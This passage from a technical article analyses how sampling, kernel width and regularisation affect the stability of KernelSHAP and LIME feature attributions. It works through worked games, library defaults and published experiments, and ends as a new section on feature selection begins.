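| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | {1} and {1, 3} |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | {1} and {2} |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |
| No unique answer | 3 | {1} and {2, 3} |

None of the choices gives the exact values, although the 12 unique answers average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Two of those answers give feature 3 a score as large in magnitude as any other in the explanation. Permutation sampling always gives feature 3 a score of 0 in this game, because its marginal contribution is 0 in every order.

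### When the fit is undetermined

The three choices without a unique answer each consist of a coalition and its complement, which contains the features that the coalition leaves out. For example, {1} gives the equation $\beta_1=0$, while {2, 3} gives $\beta_2+\beta_3=0$, which is the same as $\beta_1=1$ because the total is 1. The best fit is $\beta_1=0.5$, which happens to be correct, but the sample doesn't determine how features 2 and 3 should divide the other 0.5. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and even (0.5, 10, −9.5) all fit equally well.

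Mayer and Wüthrich use the constraint to eliminate one coefficient, which leaves $d-1$ unknowns. Each sampled coalition gives one row of a data matrix, and the solution is unique only if the matrix has full column rank, $d-1$. A coalition and its complement give the same row with opposite signs, so the pair adds at most one to the rank.

Covert and Lee's formula requires slightly more data, because $\hat A$ is invertible only if the sample contains $d$ linearly independent coalitions. The formula therefore fails for {1} and {1, 3}, even though the constrained problem has a unique solution. A program avoids this failure if it first uses the constraint to eliminate one coefficient.

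If the fit is undetermined, the program has to stop or use an extra rule to pick a solution. A common rule in numerical software is to choose the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For {1} and {2, 3}, that gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The program would return the same result every time it sampled these two coalitions, but the equal split between features 2 and 3 comes from the rule, not the model.

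A unique solution can also depend on very little data. Suppose a run draws {1} and {2, 3} 49 times each and {2} once. The first 98 draws fix feature 1's score at 0.5, and the single draw of {2} determines the other two, giving (0.5, 0, 0.5). If the last draw had been {1, 3}, the result would have been (0.5, 1, −0.5). In such an ill-conditioned regression, small changes in the data can cause large changes in some coefficients. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a more stable linear solver for KernelSHAP in version 0.44.0. A better solver reduces rounding errors, but it cannot recover information about features 2 and 3 that the sample lacks.

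With more features, the regression can tell two of them apart only through coalitions that contain one and not the other. The chance that a random draw does this has a simple form. The algorithm draws a coalition of size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, and a random coalition of that size separates two given features with probability $2k(d-k)/(d(d-1))$. The factors $k(d-k)$ cancel, and the overall probability is

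$$\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{d-1}}$$

With 16 features, about 30% of sampled coalitions include one of two given features but not the other, so a sample of 25 contains only seven or eight such coalitions on average.

Captum's *KernelShap*, a function for explaining PyTorch models, has a default budget of 25 coalitions in its signature, although another line of its documentation gives 50. With more than 26 features, 25 coalitions cannot determine the fit. The documentation recommends grouping the inputs into a small number of features, and its example with 16 features uses 200 coalitions.

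### How the SHAP library spends its budget

The Python library *shap* chooses only some of its coalitions at random. Kelodjou and colleagues describe its procedure in terms of layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. The library starts with layer 1 and works towards the middle sizes, including a whole layer if random sampling with the remaining budget would draw each coalition in that layer at least once on average. When a layer fails this test, the library samples at random from that layer and all later ones.

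For 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, the library includes all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. The 910 coalitions in layer 3 would fit in the remaining 960, but the layer fails the test because only about 250 of 960 random draws would fall in it. The library therefore enumerates 240 coalitions and samples the other 960 from the 32,526 in layers 3 to 7.

The 240 enumerated coalitions carry about 51% of the total kernel weight and are the same in every run, but most of the 960 sampled coalitions change from run to run. The sampled coalitions share the remaining 49% of the weight, so each one gets much more weight than it would in the full regression. A sampled coalition of seven features gets more than 70 times as much.

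Olsen and Jullum identify another source of variation in the weights. The library weights a sampled coalition by how often it was drawn, so a coalition drawn twice gets double the weight of one of the same size drawn once. The library also limits the number of draws to four times the budget left for sampling, so repeated draws can leave it with fewer distinct coalitions than the user requested. Olsen and Jullum examined version 0.46.0, and the release notes list no change to how coalitions are chosen up to version 0.52.0, from May 2026.

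Including layer 1 guarantees a unique fit, because it contains every single-feature coalition. By the library's rule, this requires a budget of at least

$$2(d-1)\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1{d-1}\right)$$

which is about 51 for ten features and 91 for 15. With a smaller budget, all the coalitions are random and the fit may be undetermined.

The default budget is $2d+2048$, according to the SHAP library's documentation, which is far above this threshold for most tabular data. The following table shows the library's rule applied to this default. The counts leave out the empty and full coalitions.

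| Features | Coalitions | Default budget | Share covered | Enumerated | Kernel weight enumerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | 100% | 2,046 | 100% |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% | 596 | 71% |
| 15 | 32,766 | 2,078 | 6% | 240 | 51% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% | 420 | 45% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 0.0002% | 60 | 26% |

With up to 11 features, the default budget covers every coalition, so coalition sampling causes no variation between runs. Any remaining differences must come from another source, such as a new draw of background rows. Since version 0.47.0, the library also keeps only ten features by default, so an explanation with 11 features may still differ from the exact Shapley values. From 12 features on, the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, while the default budget barely grows.

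At 20 features, the library evaluates one coalition in 500, but the ones it always includes carry almost half the kernel weight, so the small share evaluated makes the problem look worse than it is. Neither figure gives the size of the error, which also depends on how strongly the features interact. A nearly additive model with 30 features can have more stable explanations than a model with 12 features and strong interactions.

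The *KernelSHAP* implementation in Seldon's Alibi library has the same default budget. Its documentation recommends trying different numbers of samples to see how much the scores vary before deploying with a reduced budget.

### Bias and variance

Because $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are both random and the formula combines them nonlinearly, KernelSHAP's estimates need not average to the exact Shapley values. To find out whether this matters, Covert and Lee built an unbiased version that replaces $\hat A$ with its exact expected value and estimates only $b$. That expected value depends only on how the algorithm draws coalitions, so a program can calculate it without running the model. In the three-feature game, for example, each diagonal entry is 1/2 and every other entry is 1/6.

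In Covert and Lee's 250 runs on one census-income prediction, variance made up nearly all the error, and the original KernelSHAP varied much less than the unbiased version. They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs of 256 coalitions per prediction. The figures below are averages of the variance, summed over features.

| Dataset | Original KernelSHAP | Unbiased version |
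|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0007 | 0.0208 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0006 | 0.0125 |
| German credit | 0.0002 | 0.2561 |

The measured squared bias of the original version rounded to 0.0000 on all three datasets, but the true value may not have been exactly zero, because an average over 100 runs still contains some noise. The unbiased version indicates the size of this noise. Its measured squared bias was 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0026, about a hundredth of its variance each time, as expected from noise alone. The results still show that the original version's bias was small relative to its variance on the census and bank data.

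The original version varies less because errors in $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ partly cancel. Let $r(S)$ be the part of a coalition's value that the exact Shapley values fail to reproduce:

$$r(S)=v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

The sampled coalitions affect the error of the original version only through these residuals and the matrix that multiplies them. If the model is additive, all the residuals are zero, and Mayer and Wüthrich note that KernelSHAP is then exact once the data matrix has full rank. In the unbiased version, $\hat b$ changes from run to run while the matrix stays fixed, so the scores vary even for an additive model.

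This advantage depends on the model being close to additive. In the three-feature game, which consists entirely of an interaction, the unbiased version does slightly better. With many draws, its variance summed over the three features is about $0.83/n$, compared with $1/n$ for the original. On real data, Covert and Lee found that the original did so much better that they recommend it for practical use.

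Mayer and Wüthrich object that KernelSHAP cannot be strictly unbiased, because any finite number of independent draws may leave the fit undetermined, with no single estimate to average. In the three-feature game, this happens if all $n$ draws come from the same complementary pair, which has probability $3^{1-n}$: one in three for two draws, one in 81 for five and about one in 20,000 for ten. The objection therefore matters in practice only for very small samples.

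### How fast the error falls

Covert and Lee also checked how the variance changed with the number of coalitions. On the census, bank and credit data, the variance multiplied by $n$ stayed roughly constant, so the standard error fell as $1/\sqrt n$. They could not prove this for the original KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich did so in 2025, for independent draws. As $n$ grows, the estimates approach a normal distribution around the exact values:

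$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\;\to\;\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;J^{-1}HJ^{-1}\bigr),\qquad J=\mathbb E[uu^\top],\quad H=\mathbb E[r^2uu^\top]$$

Here $u$ is a coalition's row in the data matrix after eliminating the last coefficient, and $r$ is its residual. The matrix $J$ depends only on how the algorithm draws coalitions, while $H$ also depends on the model. Stronger interactions leave larger residuals, which make the estimates more variable.

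In the three-feature game, the squared residual is 0.25 for {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and zero for {3} and {1, 2}. Eliminating feature 3 and working through the matrices gives

$$J=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\frac1{12}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{-1}HJ^{-1}=\frac1{12}\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{5/12}/\sqrt n\approx0.65/\sqrt n$ for features 1 and 2. Feature 3's score is 1 minus the sum of the other two, so its standard error is about $0.41/\sqrt n$. With 100 draws, the standard errors are about 0.065 for features 1 and 2 and 0.041 for feature 3.

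Permutation sampling can evaluate 50 orders with the same number of coalition evaluations, since each order requires two coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Its standard error is 0.071 for features 1 and 2, and zero for feature 3. KernelSHAP is slightly more accurate for features 1 and 2, but it adds noise to the score for feature 3, which the model does not use. A small non-zero KernelSHAP score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model uses a feature.

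The negative entries in the last matrix show that the errors in the estimated SHAP values of features 1 and 2 tend to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8. This makes the features' ranking less stable than it would be if the errors were independent.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on the same four-feature game they used for permutation sampling. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 draws, and kept only samples that gave a unique fit. The predicted standard deviation closely matched the observed one at every size. But four features have only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so even the smallest sample drew each of them about 18 times on average. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the formula works when KernelSHAP samples only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

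With few draws, the true error is likely to be larger than the formula predicts, because the formula ignores random variation in the data matrix. Ordinary regression gives a rough idea of the difference. With $p$ normally distributed predictors and independent noise, the variance of the coefficients is proportional to $1/(n-p-1)$ instead of $1/n$. For 16 features, the constraint leaves 15 free coefficients, so with 25 draws the variance is proportional to 1/9 instead of 1/25, and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. With 2,000 draws, the correction is negligible. Coalitions are not normally distributed, so the exact factor will differ.

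The formula does not describe the SHAP library exactly either, because the library enumerates some layers and collects distinct coalitions. When the budget is close to the total number of coalitions, the library's error falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and it reaches zero once all coalitions are included.

### Twenty explanations of one bean

With a small budget, KernelSHAP can list different top features when it explains the same prediction again. Kelodjou and colleagues explained one bean from the dry-bean dataset 20 times, with a budget of 200 coalitions each time, and the lists of top features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.74. The dataset has 16 features, for which the library's default would be 2,080 coalitions. At 200, the library enumerates only the 32 coalitions in layer 1 and samples the other 168 from more than 65,000.

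The value 0.74 seems inconsistent with the paper's formula, which compares all the runs at once. If each run selects exactly four features and the lists are not all identical, at most three features are common to all runs and at least five appear across all runs, so the result can be at most 3/5, or 0.6. The reported value is presumably an average of several comparisons. If it is an average over pairs of runs, it could mean that 35% of pairs have identical lists and 65% differ in one feature.

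The experiment also does not isolate the regression's error, because Kelodjou and colleagues limited each explanation to four features with non-zero scores. The lists therefore reflect both the random coalitions and the selection step. If the fourth and fifth features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can swap them, while a much larger change in the top feature's score may leave the list unchanged. Without the limit, nearly every run would give all 16 features non-zero scores, and the same measure would be close to 1 however much those scores varied.

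## How perturbations and kernel width affect a LIME fit

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear model, but it uses a function called a kernel to weight each perturbation by its distance from the explained input. The kernel width sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It affects both which part of the model's behaviour the surrogate describes and how many perturbations noticeably influence the fit.

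### From one applicant to a set of coefficients

Suppose a bank uses LIME's Python library to explain a prediction about one applicant, based on ten numerical features. By default, the library divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create a perturbation, it independently picks a bin for each feature, with probability equal to the bin's share of the training rows, and then draws a value from inside that bin. Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling* that sampling the features independently discards the correlations between them, so some perturbations may combine values that never occur together in reality.

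The library then runs the model on every perturbation. For each feature, the surrogate's input is 1 if the perturbation falls in the applicant's bin and 0 otherwise. The income coefficient therefore estimates how the prediction changes when income moves into the applicant's bin from one of the other three. It can jump if the applicant's own income crosses a bin boundary. If users turn binning off, the library draws each feature from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and standard deviation and fits the surrogate to the standardised values.

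Next, the library measures the distance $D_j$ between each perturbation and the explained input, and converts it to a weight:

$$w_j=\exp\left(-\frac{D_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the kernel width. Papers on LIME usually omit the factor of 2, which appears here because the library's code takes the square root of their formula.

Finally, the library fits the surrogate by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\bigl(f(z_j)-\beta_0-\beta^\top u_j\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

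where $\beta$ holds the attributions, $z_j$ is the $j$-th perturbation, $u_j$ is its description in zeros and ones (or standardised values), and $\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

For text, the features are the distinct words of the document. The library picks at random how many words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of them. For images, the features are segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The library hides each segment with probability one half, by default replacing it with its average colour. The documentation of the LIME library gives these default settings:

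| Data | Perturbations | Distance | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 5,000 | Euclidean | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features |
| Text | 5,000 | Cosine | 25 |
| Images | 1,000 | Cosine | 0.25 |

A perturbation's cosine distance is one minus the square root of the share of words or segments it keeps. The text code multiplies this distance by 100, so a width of 25 for text has the same effect as 0.25 for images. In both cases, a perturbation that keeps half the words or segments has a weight of about 0.5.

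### How many perturbations count

The number of perturbations can be a poor guide to how much information the fit contains, because some may have almost no weight. The effective sample size corrects for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. One weight of 1 and nine of 0.1 give $1.9^2/1.09$, or about 3.3, so an average of ten values with these weights is roughly as variable as a plain average of three or four.

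At the library's defaults, the effective sample size is large. With ten binned features, it is about 4,920 for 5,000 perturbations. Even a perturbation that shares no bin with the applicant has a weight of 0.41. The effective sample size is about 3,300 for 5,000 perturbations of a long document, and about 940 for 1,000 perturbations of an image with 40 segments.

The picture changes when an analyst turns binning off and narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local. If $x$ is the explained input, measured in standard deviations from the mean of each feature, a large sample gives approximately

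$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}\right)^{d/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{(1+\sigma^2)(2+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

With a width of 0.5 and an applicant who is exactly average in all ten features, the formula gives $5{,}000\times0.6^{10}$, or about 30. A typical perturbation has a squared distance of 10 from this applicant and a weight of $e^{-20}$, about two billionths. Only about 18 of the 5,000 perturbations have a squared distance below 2, which gives them weights above 0.018. The surrogate's 11 coefficients, including the intercept, are therefore estimated from the equivalent of about 30 perturbations.

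The calculation leaves out the input being explained, which the library adds to the data with a weight of 1. The 5,000 perturbations in this example have a total weight of only about 1.6.

The next table repeats the calculation for other widths and for a second applicant, who is one standard deviation above average in every feature. The last two columns give the centre and spread of the second applicant's weighted perturbations in each feature, measured in standard deviations of the training data.

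| Kernel width | Effective sample size, average applicant | Effective sample size, second applicant | Centre | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 4,460 | 3,660 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1,190 | 220 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 360 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | a handful | 0.80 | 0.45 |

At the default width, the surrogate for the second applicant describes a region centred close to the average of the data and almost as wide as the whole training set. The explanation may be repeatable, but it has little to do with this applicant. At a width of 0.5, the region is much closer to the applicant, but a handful of random perturbations determine the result.

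The second applicant has fewer useful perturbations because the library centres its draws on the feature means. For continuous features without binning, the *sample_around_instance* option centres the draws on the explained input instead. With this option, every applicant has the effective sample size shown in the second column.

Gruber's experiments fit this pattern. Gruber explained a random forest's house-price predictions 100 times each for an average house and an artificial one with the maximum value of every feature. The coefficients varied more for the extreme house. But adding features to the dataset did not consistently make the coefficients less stable. One likely reason is that the default kernel width grows with $\sqrt d$, which keeps the effective sample size from collapsing as $d$ increases.

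### A narrow kernel or a wide one

LIME's data contains no noise, because the model always returns the same output for the same perturbation. Apart from the effect of the penalty, LIME's coefficients vary for the same reason as KernelSHAP's. The surrogate cannot match the model everywhere, and each sample contains different mismatches. Gruber found much more stable coefficients when explaining a linear regression than when explaining a decision tree.

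Narrowing the kernel therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces the effective sample size, but it can also reduce the mismatches, since a smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter distance. For a smooth model and a kernel that is already narrow, without a penalty, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^{\,1-d/2}}{\sqrt n}$$

Narrowing the kernel reduces the error with one feature, makes little difference with two, and increases the error with more. With ten features, halving the width multiplies the standard error by about 16, and undoing that would take 256 times as many perturbations. The error can be worse for models with jumps, such as decision trees, because the mismatch at a jump does not shrink as the kernel narrows.

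The one-feature case applies only when the kernel is narrow compared with the bends in the model's curve. Gruber explained a point on a sine-shaped curve twice, with the same settings but different random seeds, and the two fitted lines were completely different. Increasing the number of perturbations made the difference negligible. Widening the kernel also brought the lines closer together, but they no longer described the curve near the point.

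A very narrow kernel can reduce every attribution to zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this in *s-LIME* when they explained a random forest trained on wine data, without binning and with a kernel width of 0.1. Almost all the weight was on the explained wine itself, and a single point can't show how the prediction changes with a feature. At widths of 0.75 and 100, the attributions were not zero, but the features ranked in a different order at each width. This difference need not be sampling noise, because the two widths cover regions of different size.

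The remedy proposed by Gaudel and colleagues, s-LIME, draws perturbations at distances comparable to the kernel width and weights them equally. As the width shrinks, s-LIME's coefficients for a smooth model approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each feature. But a random forest's output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues therefore suggest a larger width or a rule-based surrogate for such models.

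### GLIME's diagnosis and its limits

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced LIME's instability on images to the same loss of weight. They set the kernel width to 0.25 and used Euclidean distance, so the squared distance is the number of hidden segments. In their formula, which omits the factor of 2, hiding one segment reduces the weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, and hiding ten of 20 reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. LIME hides each segment with probability one half, so with 20 segments only about two perturbations in 100,000 hide one segment or none.

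With such weights, the surrogate has to match the output for the original image, but little else constrains it. The ridge penalty then pulls the coefficients towards zero, and the small scores that remain depend on which perturbations are closest to the original. If the closest one hides only segments 3 and 8, those two segments get almost identical scores, and the rest get far smaller ones. Another run will probably have a different closest perturbation and a different ranking.

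Tan and colleagues explained 100 photographs ten times each and compared the top 20 segments from each run. At a kernel width of 0.25, the average Jaccard similarity was only about 0.4 (11 or 12 shared segments), even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Removing the distance weights made LIME more stable at small widths, and removing the penalty helped less. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference, as expected if vanishing weights cause the problem. The surrogates at 0.25 also explained almost none of the variation in the model's output.

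Their alternative, GLIME-Binomial, puts the weights into the random draw. It keeps each segment with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all perturbations equal weight, so the effective sample size equals the number drawn. With unlimited samples it gives the same surrogate as LIME. Tan and colleagues also derived how many perturbations guarantee a given accuracy. Apart from powers of $d$ and a logarithm, the number grows as $2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME and $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME-Binomial. Both numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so the comparison does not prove that LIME always needs exponentially more. In the experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations at a width of 0.25 with 200 to 400 perturbations.

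With 1,024 perturbations, GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard similarity was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5. At 0.25, the formula hides a given segment with a probability of about one in nine million. For an image with 40 segments, the chance that any of the 1,024 perturbations differs from the original is below 1%. If the experiment followed the formula, runs at this width agreed largely because they all evaluated the same unchanged image. The much lower similarity at 0.5 is a better measure of the method's stability.

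The experiments also do not show how the library behaves by default. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because the original LIME paper recommends it for images, but the library now uses cosine distance, which gives nearly all perturbations useful weights at a width of 0.25. Their closest setting to this is a width of 5, where hiding half of 40 segments gives a weight of about 0.45. The similarity of 0.661 at that width corresponds to about 16 shared segments out of 20, so explanations can vary noticeably even when few perturbations have negligible weight.

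GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds random noise to the image's pixels. Its similarity ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across all widths and sample sizes in the same test. However, it measures how the output responds to small pixel changes rather than to hidden segments, so its stability is not directly comparable with LIME's.

### Searching for a width with OptiLIME

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates the choice of kernel width. It measures fit quality by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. On a toy problem with one feature, widening the kernel lowered $R^2$ and raised an index of how well the coefficients agreed between runs. The user therefore sets a target $R^2$, and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that meets it.

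The search maximises a score equal to $R^2$ when the fit is at or below the target $\tilde R^2$, and to $2\tilde R^2-R^2$ when it is above. With a target of 0.9, fits of 0.85 and 0.95 both score 0.85. The penalty for exceeding the target pushes the search towards wider kernels. The score does not measure agreement between runs, so the method relies on stability rising with width. Each trial also uses new random perturbations, so two searches for the same input can return different widths.

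On the toy problem, 20 random trials followed by 40 guided ones gave a kernel width of about 0.3. The paper's formula divides the squared distance by the width itself, so this value is not directly comparable with the library's settings.

Visani and colleagues then explained a model of mortality risk, trained on US health-survey data with 79 features from 14,407 people. For two people, they again set the target to 0.9 and used 40 trials. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. The second person's explanation needed a smaller width to reach the target and was less stable.

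One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the first person, aged 65, and by 0.79 for the second, aged 49. The kernel widths differed, so the two figures are averages over regions of different sizes, which may explain some of the gap.

$R^2$ does not always fall as the kernel widens. In Gaudel and colleagues' wine example, narrow kernels gave the worst fits, and $R^2$ did not change steadily with width. Tan and colleagues also found an $R^2$ close to zero at small widths. The ridge penalty probably explains why the papers disagree. Visani and colleagues argue for removing it because LIME's data has no noise, while the other two papers report results with LIME's usual fit, which includes the penalty. With the penalty in place, a search for the width that gives a target $R^2$ may find two widths or none.

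OptiLIME also takes substantial computation. At 5,000 perturbations per trial, 40 trials require 200,000 model runs. Using all of those runs for a single fit at a fixed width would cut its standard error by a factor of about six, but would not show whether the width was sensible. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also notes OptiLIME's extra computation. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that some applications need an explanation as soon as the model makes a prediction, and says that how to choose a reasonable width is still under discussion.

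### Sample counts for text and newer tests

Long texts need more perturbations because each distinct word adds a coefficient. At the default settings, the effective sample size is about two thirds of the number of perturbations. For a review with 200 distinct words, 1,000 perturbations therefore provide about 3.3 effective samples per coefficient, and 5,000 provide about 16.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much explanations change with the number of perturbations when the text and the model stay the same. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, each trained as a classifier on three text collections. They compared explanations generated with 1,000 to 7,000 perturbations to one generated with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, and 82.0% and 84.0% on the other two collections. Explanations varied more for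 longer documents.

On IMDB, small changes in the sample count produced markedly different explanations below about 4,000 samples, but further increases above that made less difference. Burger and colleagues say an earlier study greatly overestimated LIME's instability by using only 500 perturbations. The 4,000 threshold is specific to these reviews and classifiers. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of sample count, because the two explanations come from different random draws and would differ somewhat even at the same count.

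More recent work suggests that the amount of computation required remains a problem for long documents. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) write that stable LIME results on long cancer pathology reports took a lot of computation in their previous study. For the new study, which combined about 13,000 explanations, they used a faster method based on the model's gradients.

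*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026) compared LIME perturbations drawn from different distributions on tabular data. The study explained network-intrusion classifiers with 32 features, using 5,000 perturbations and 30 runs per setting. With decision trees as both the classifier and the surrogate, the top-10 feature lists had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.71 under normally distributed perturbations. Skewed distributions often gave more consistent lists, and the best combination of classifier, surrogate and distribution reached 0.99.

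These differences do not show which distribution is best, because changing the distribution also changes the region that the surrogate describes. The study also covers only three test inputs. Its most useful result for LIME's standard linear surrogate is the poor fit to one classifier, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, for which $R^2$ was only 0.047 with normally distributed perturbations. A larger sample would make the surrogate's coefficients more repeatable, but a linear surrogate would still miss about 95% of the variation in the classifier's output.

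## What regularisation and feature selection do to the attributions

Regularisation can also make a surrogate's coefficients more repeatable without making them more accurate. A ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient smoothly, but the lasso and top-$k$ selection set some coefficients to zero, so a small change in the random sample can add a feature to the explanation or remove it.

### How a ridge penalty shrinks a coefficient

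With one feature and no intercept, the penalised sum that LIME minimises becomes $\sum_j w_j(y_j-\beta u_j)^2+\lambda\beta^2$, where $y_j$ is the model's output for perturbation $j$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat\beta_0,\qquad s=\sum_j w_ju_j^2$$

where $\hat\beta_0$ is the coefficient without a penalty. The total weighted signal $s$ grows with the number of perturbations, their weights and how far they move the feature. With $\lambda=1$, a signal of 100 keeps 99% of the coefficient, but a signal of 0.5 keeps only 33%.

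LIME's Python library sets $\lambda$ to 1 by default. With ten standardised features and 5,000 perturbations around the average applicant, $s$ is about 1,900 for each feature at the default kernel width, so the penalty has almost no effect. At a width of 0.5, the perturbations have a total weight of only 1.6 and $s$ drops to about 0.3, so the same penalty removes roughly three quarters of each coefficient.

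Heavy shrinkage can make a poor explanation look stable. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.3, the penalty is 100, and all perturbations have a weight of 1. For a standardised feature, $s$ is then roughly the number of perturbations, $n$. If the standard error without a penalty is $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty changes it to $\sqrt n/(n+100)$:

| Perturbations | Standard error, no penalty | Share kept | Average score with penalty | Standard error with penalty |
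|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 91% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.30 | 0.01 |

With the regularisation penalty, scores from 10 perturbations vary no more between runs than scores from 1,000, but the scores from 10 average only a tenth of the true value. Increasing the number of perturbations from 10 to 100 makes the explanation more accurate, but the scores also vary more between runs.

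This kind of stability does not improve the ranking. At 10 perturbations, the standard error is about as large as the score, with or without the penalty. If every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, the features keep the same order in each run, so the Jaccard similarity and the Kendall correlation do not change.

The factor can differ between features. When a feature is 1 for a share $p$ of the perturbations and 0 for the rest, and the surrogate has an intercept, the signal is the total weight times $p(1-p)$. With a total weight of 100 and $\lambda=1$, a category that covers half the perturbations keeps 96% of its coefficient, while one that covers 1% keeps 50%. Unpenalised coefficients of 0.20 for the common category and 0.30 for the rare one become 0.19 and 0.15. The penalty reverses their order, and will tend to do so in every run. With 50 times as many perturbations, the rare category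 keeps 98% of its coefficient, which restores the correct order.

Ridge shrinkage that keeps a share $k$ of the unpenalised estimate lowers the mean squared error whenever the true coefficient is less than $\sqrt{(1+k)/(1-k)}$ unpenalised standard errors from zero. This limit is about 14 standard errors when the penalty keeps 99% of the estimate, and 1.4 when it keeps 33%. A light penalty is therefore usually harmless, and it guarantees a unique fit when the perturbations alone do not determine one.

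### Shrinking towards a prior with BayLIME

Ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards zero. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BayLIME*, pull it towards a prior estimate $\mu_0$ instead. For one feature, their result is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\,\mu_0+\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat\beta_0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ratio of the prior's precision to the data's precision. A prior mean of zero gives the ridge formula. For standardised features whose perturbations each have a weight of 1, $\lambda$ acts like a number of earlier observations. With 100 perturbations, the prior gets a sixth of the total weight when $\lambda$ is 20 and two thirds when it is 200.

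The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, from a different explanation method or from a tool that inspects the model directly. Zhao and colleagues used explanations of similar inputs to explain house-price predictions, and repeated each explanation 200 times. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME's rankings agreed poorly when it used fewer than about 200 perturbations. BayLIME with a zero prior and a penalty fitted to the data did no better, which is consistent with uniform shrinkage not changing the rankings.

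An informative prior raised the agreement, and a stronger prior raised it further. In one setting, agreement first fell and then rose as the number of perturbations grew, much like the standard errors in the table above. Because the prior does not depend on the kernel width, it also made explanations less sensitive to that width.

Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design, because the prior stayed fixed while the perturbations changed. If an analyst recomputed the prior from fresh LIME runs each time, part of the noise would return. Zhao and colleagues warn that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

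The test on tampered image classifiers is more informative about accuracy. An attacker had trained these classifiers to misread traffic signs that carried a small trigger pattern, so a correct explanation should highlight the trigger. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. Each figure is the overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger, divided by their combined area and averaged over 500 images.

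| Method | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME's gains are small, but it achieved them with poor priors. In the paper's BadNet example, the reconstructed trigger missed the true one but was very close to it. BayesLIME is a separate method that uses a Bayesian fit to estimate the uncertainty of the scores.

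### Why selected features swap places

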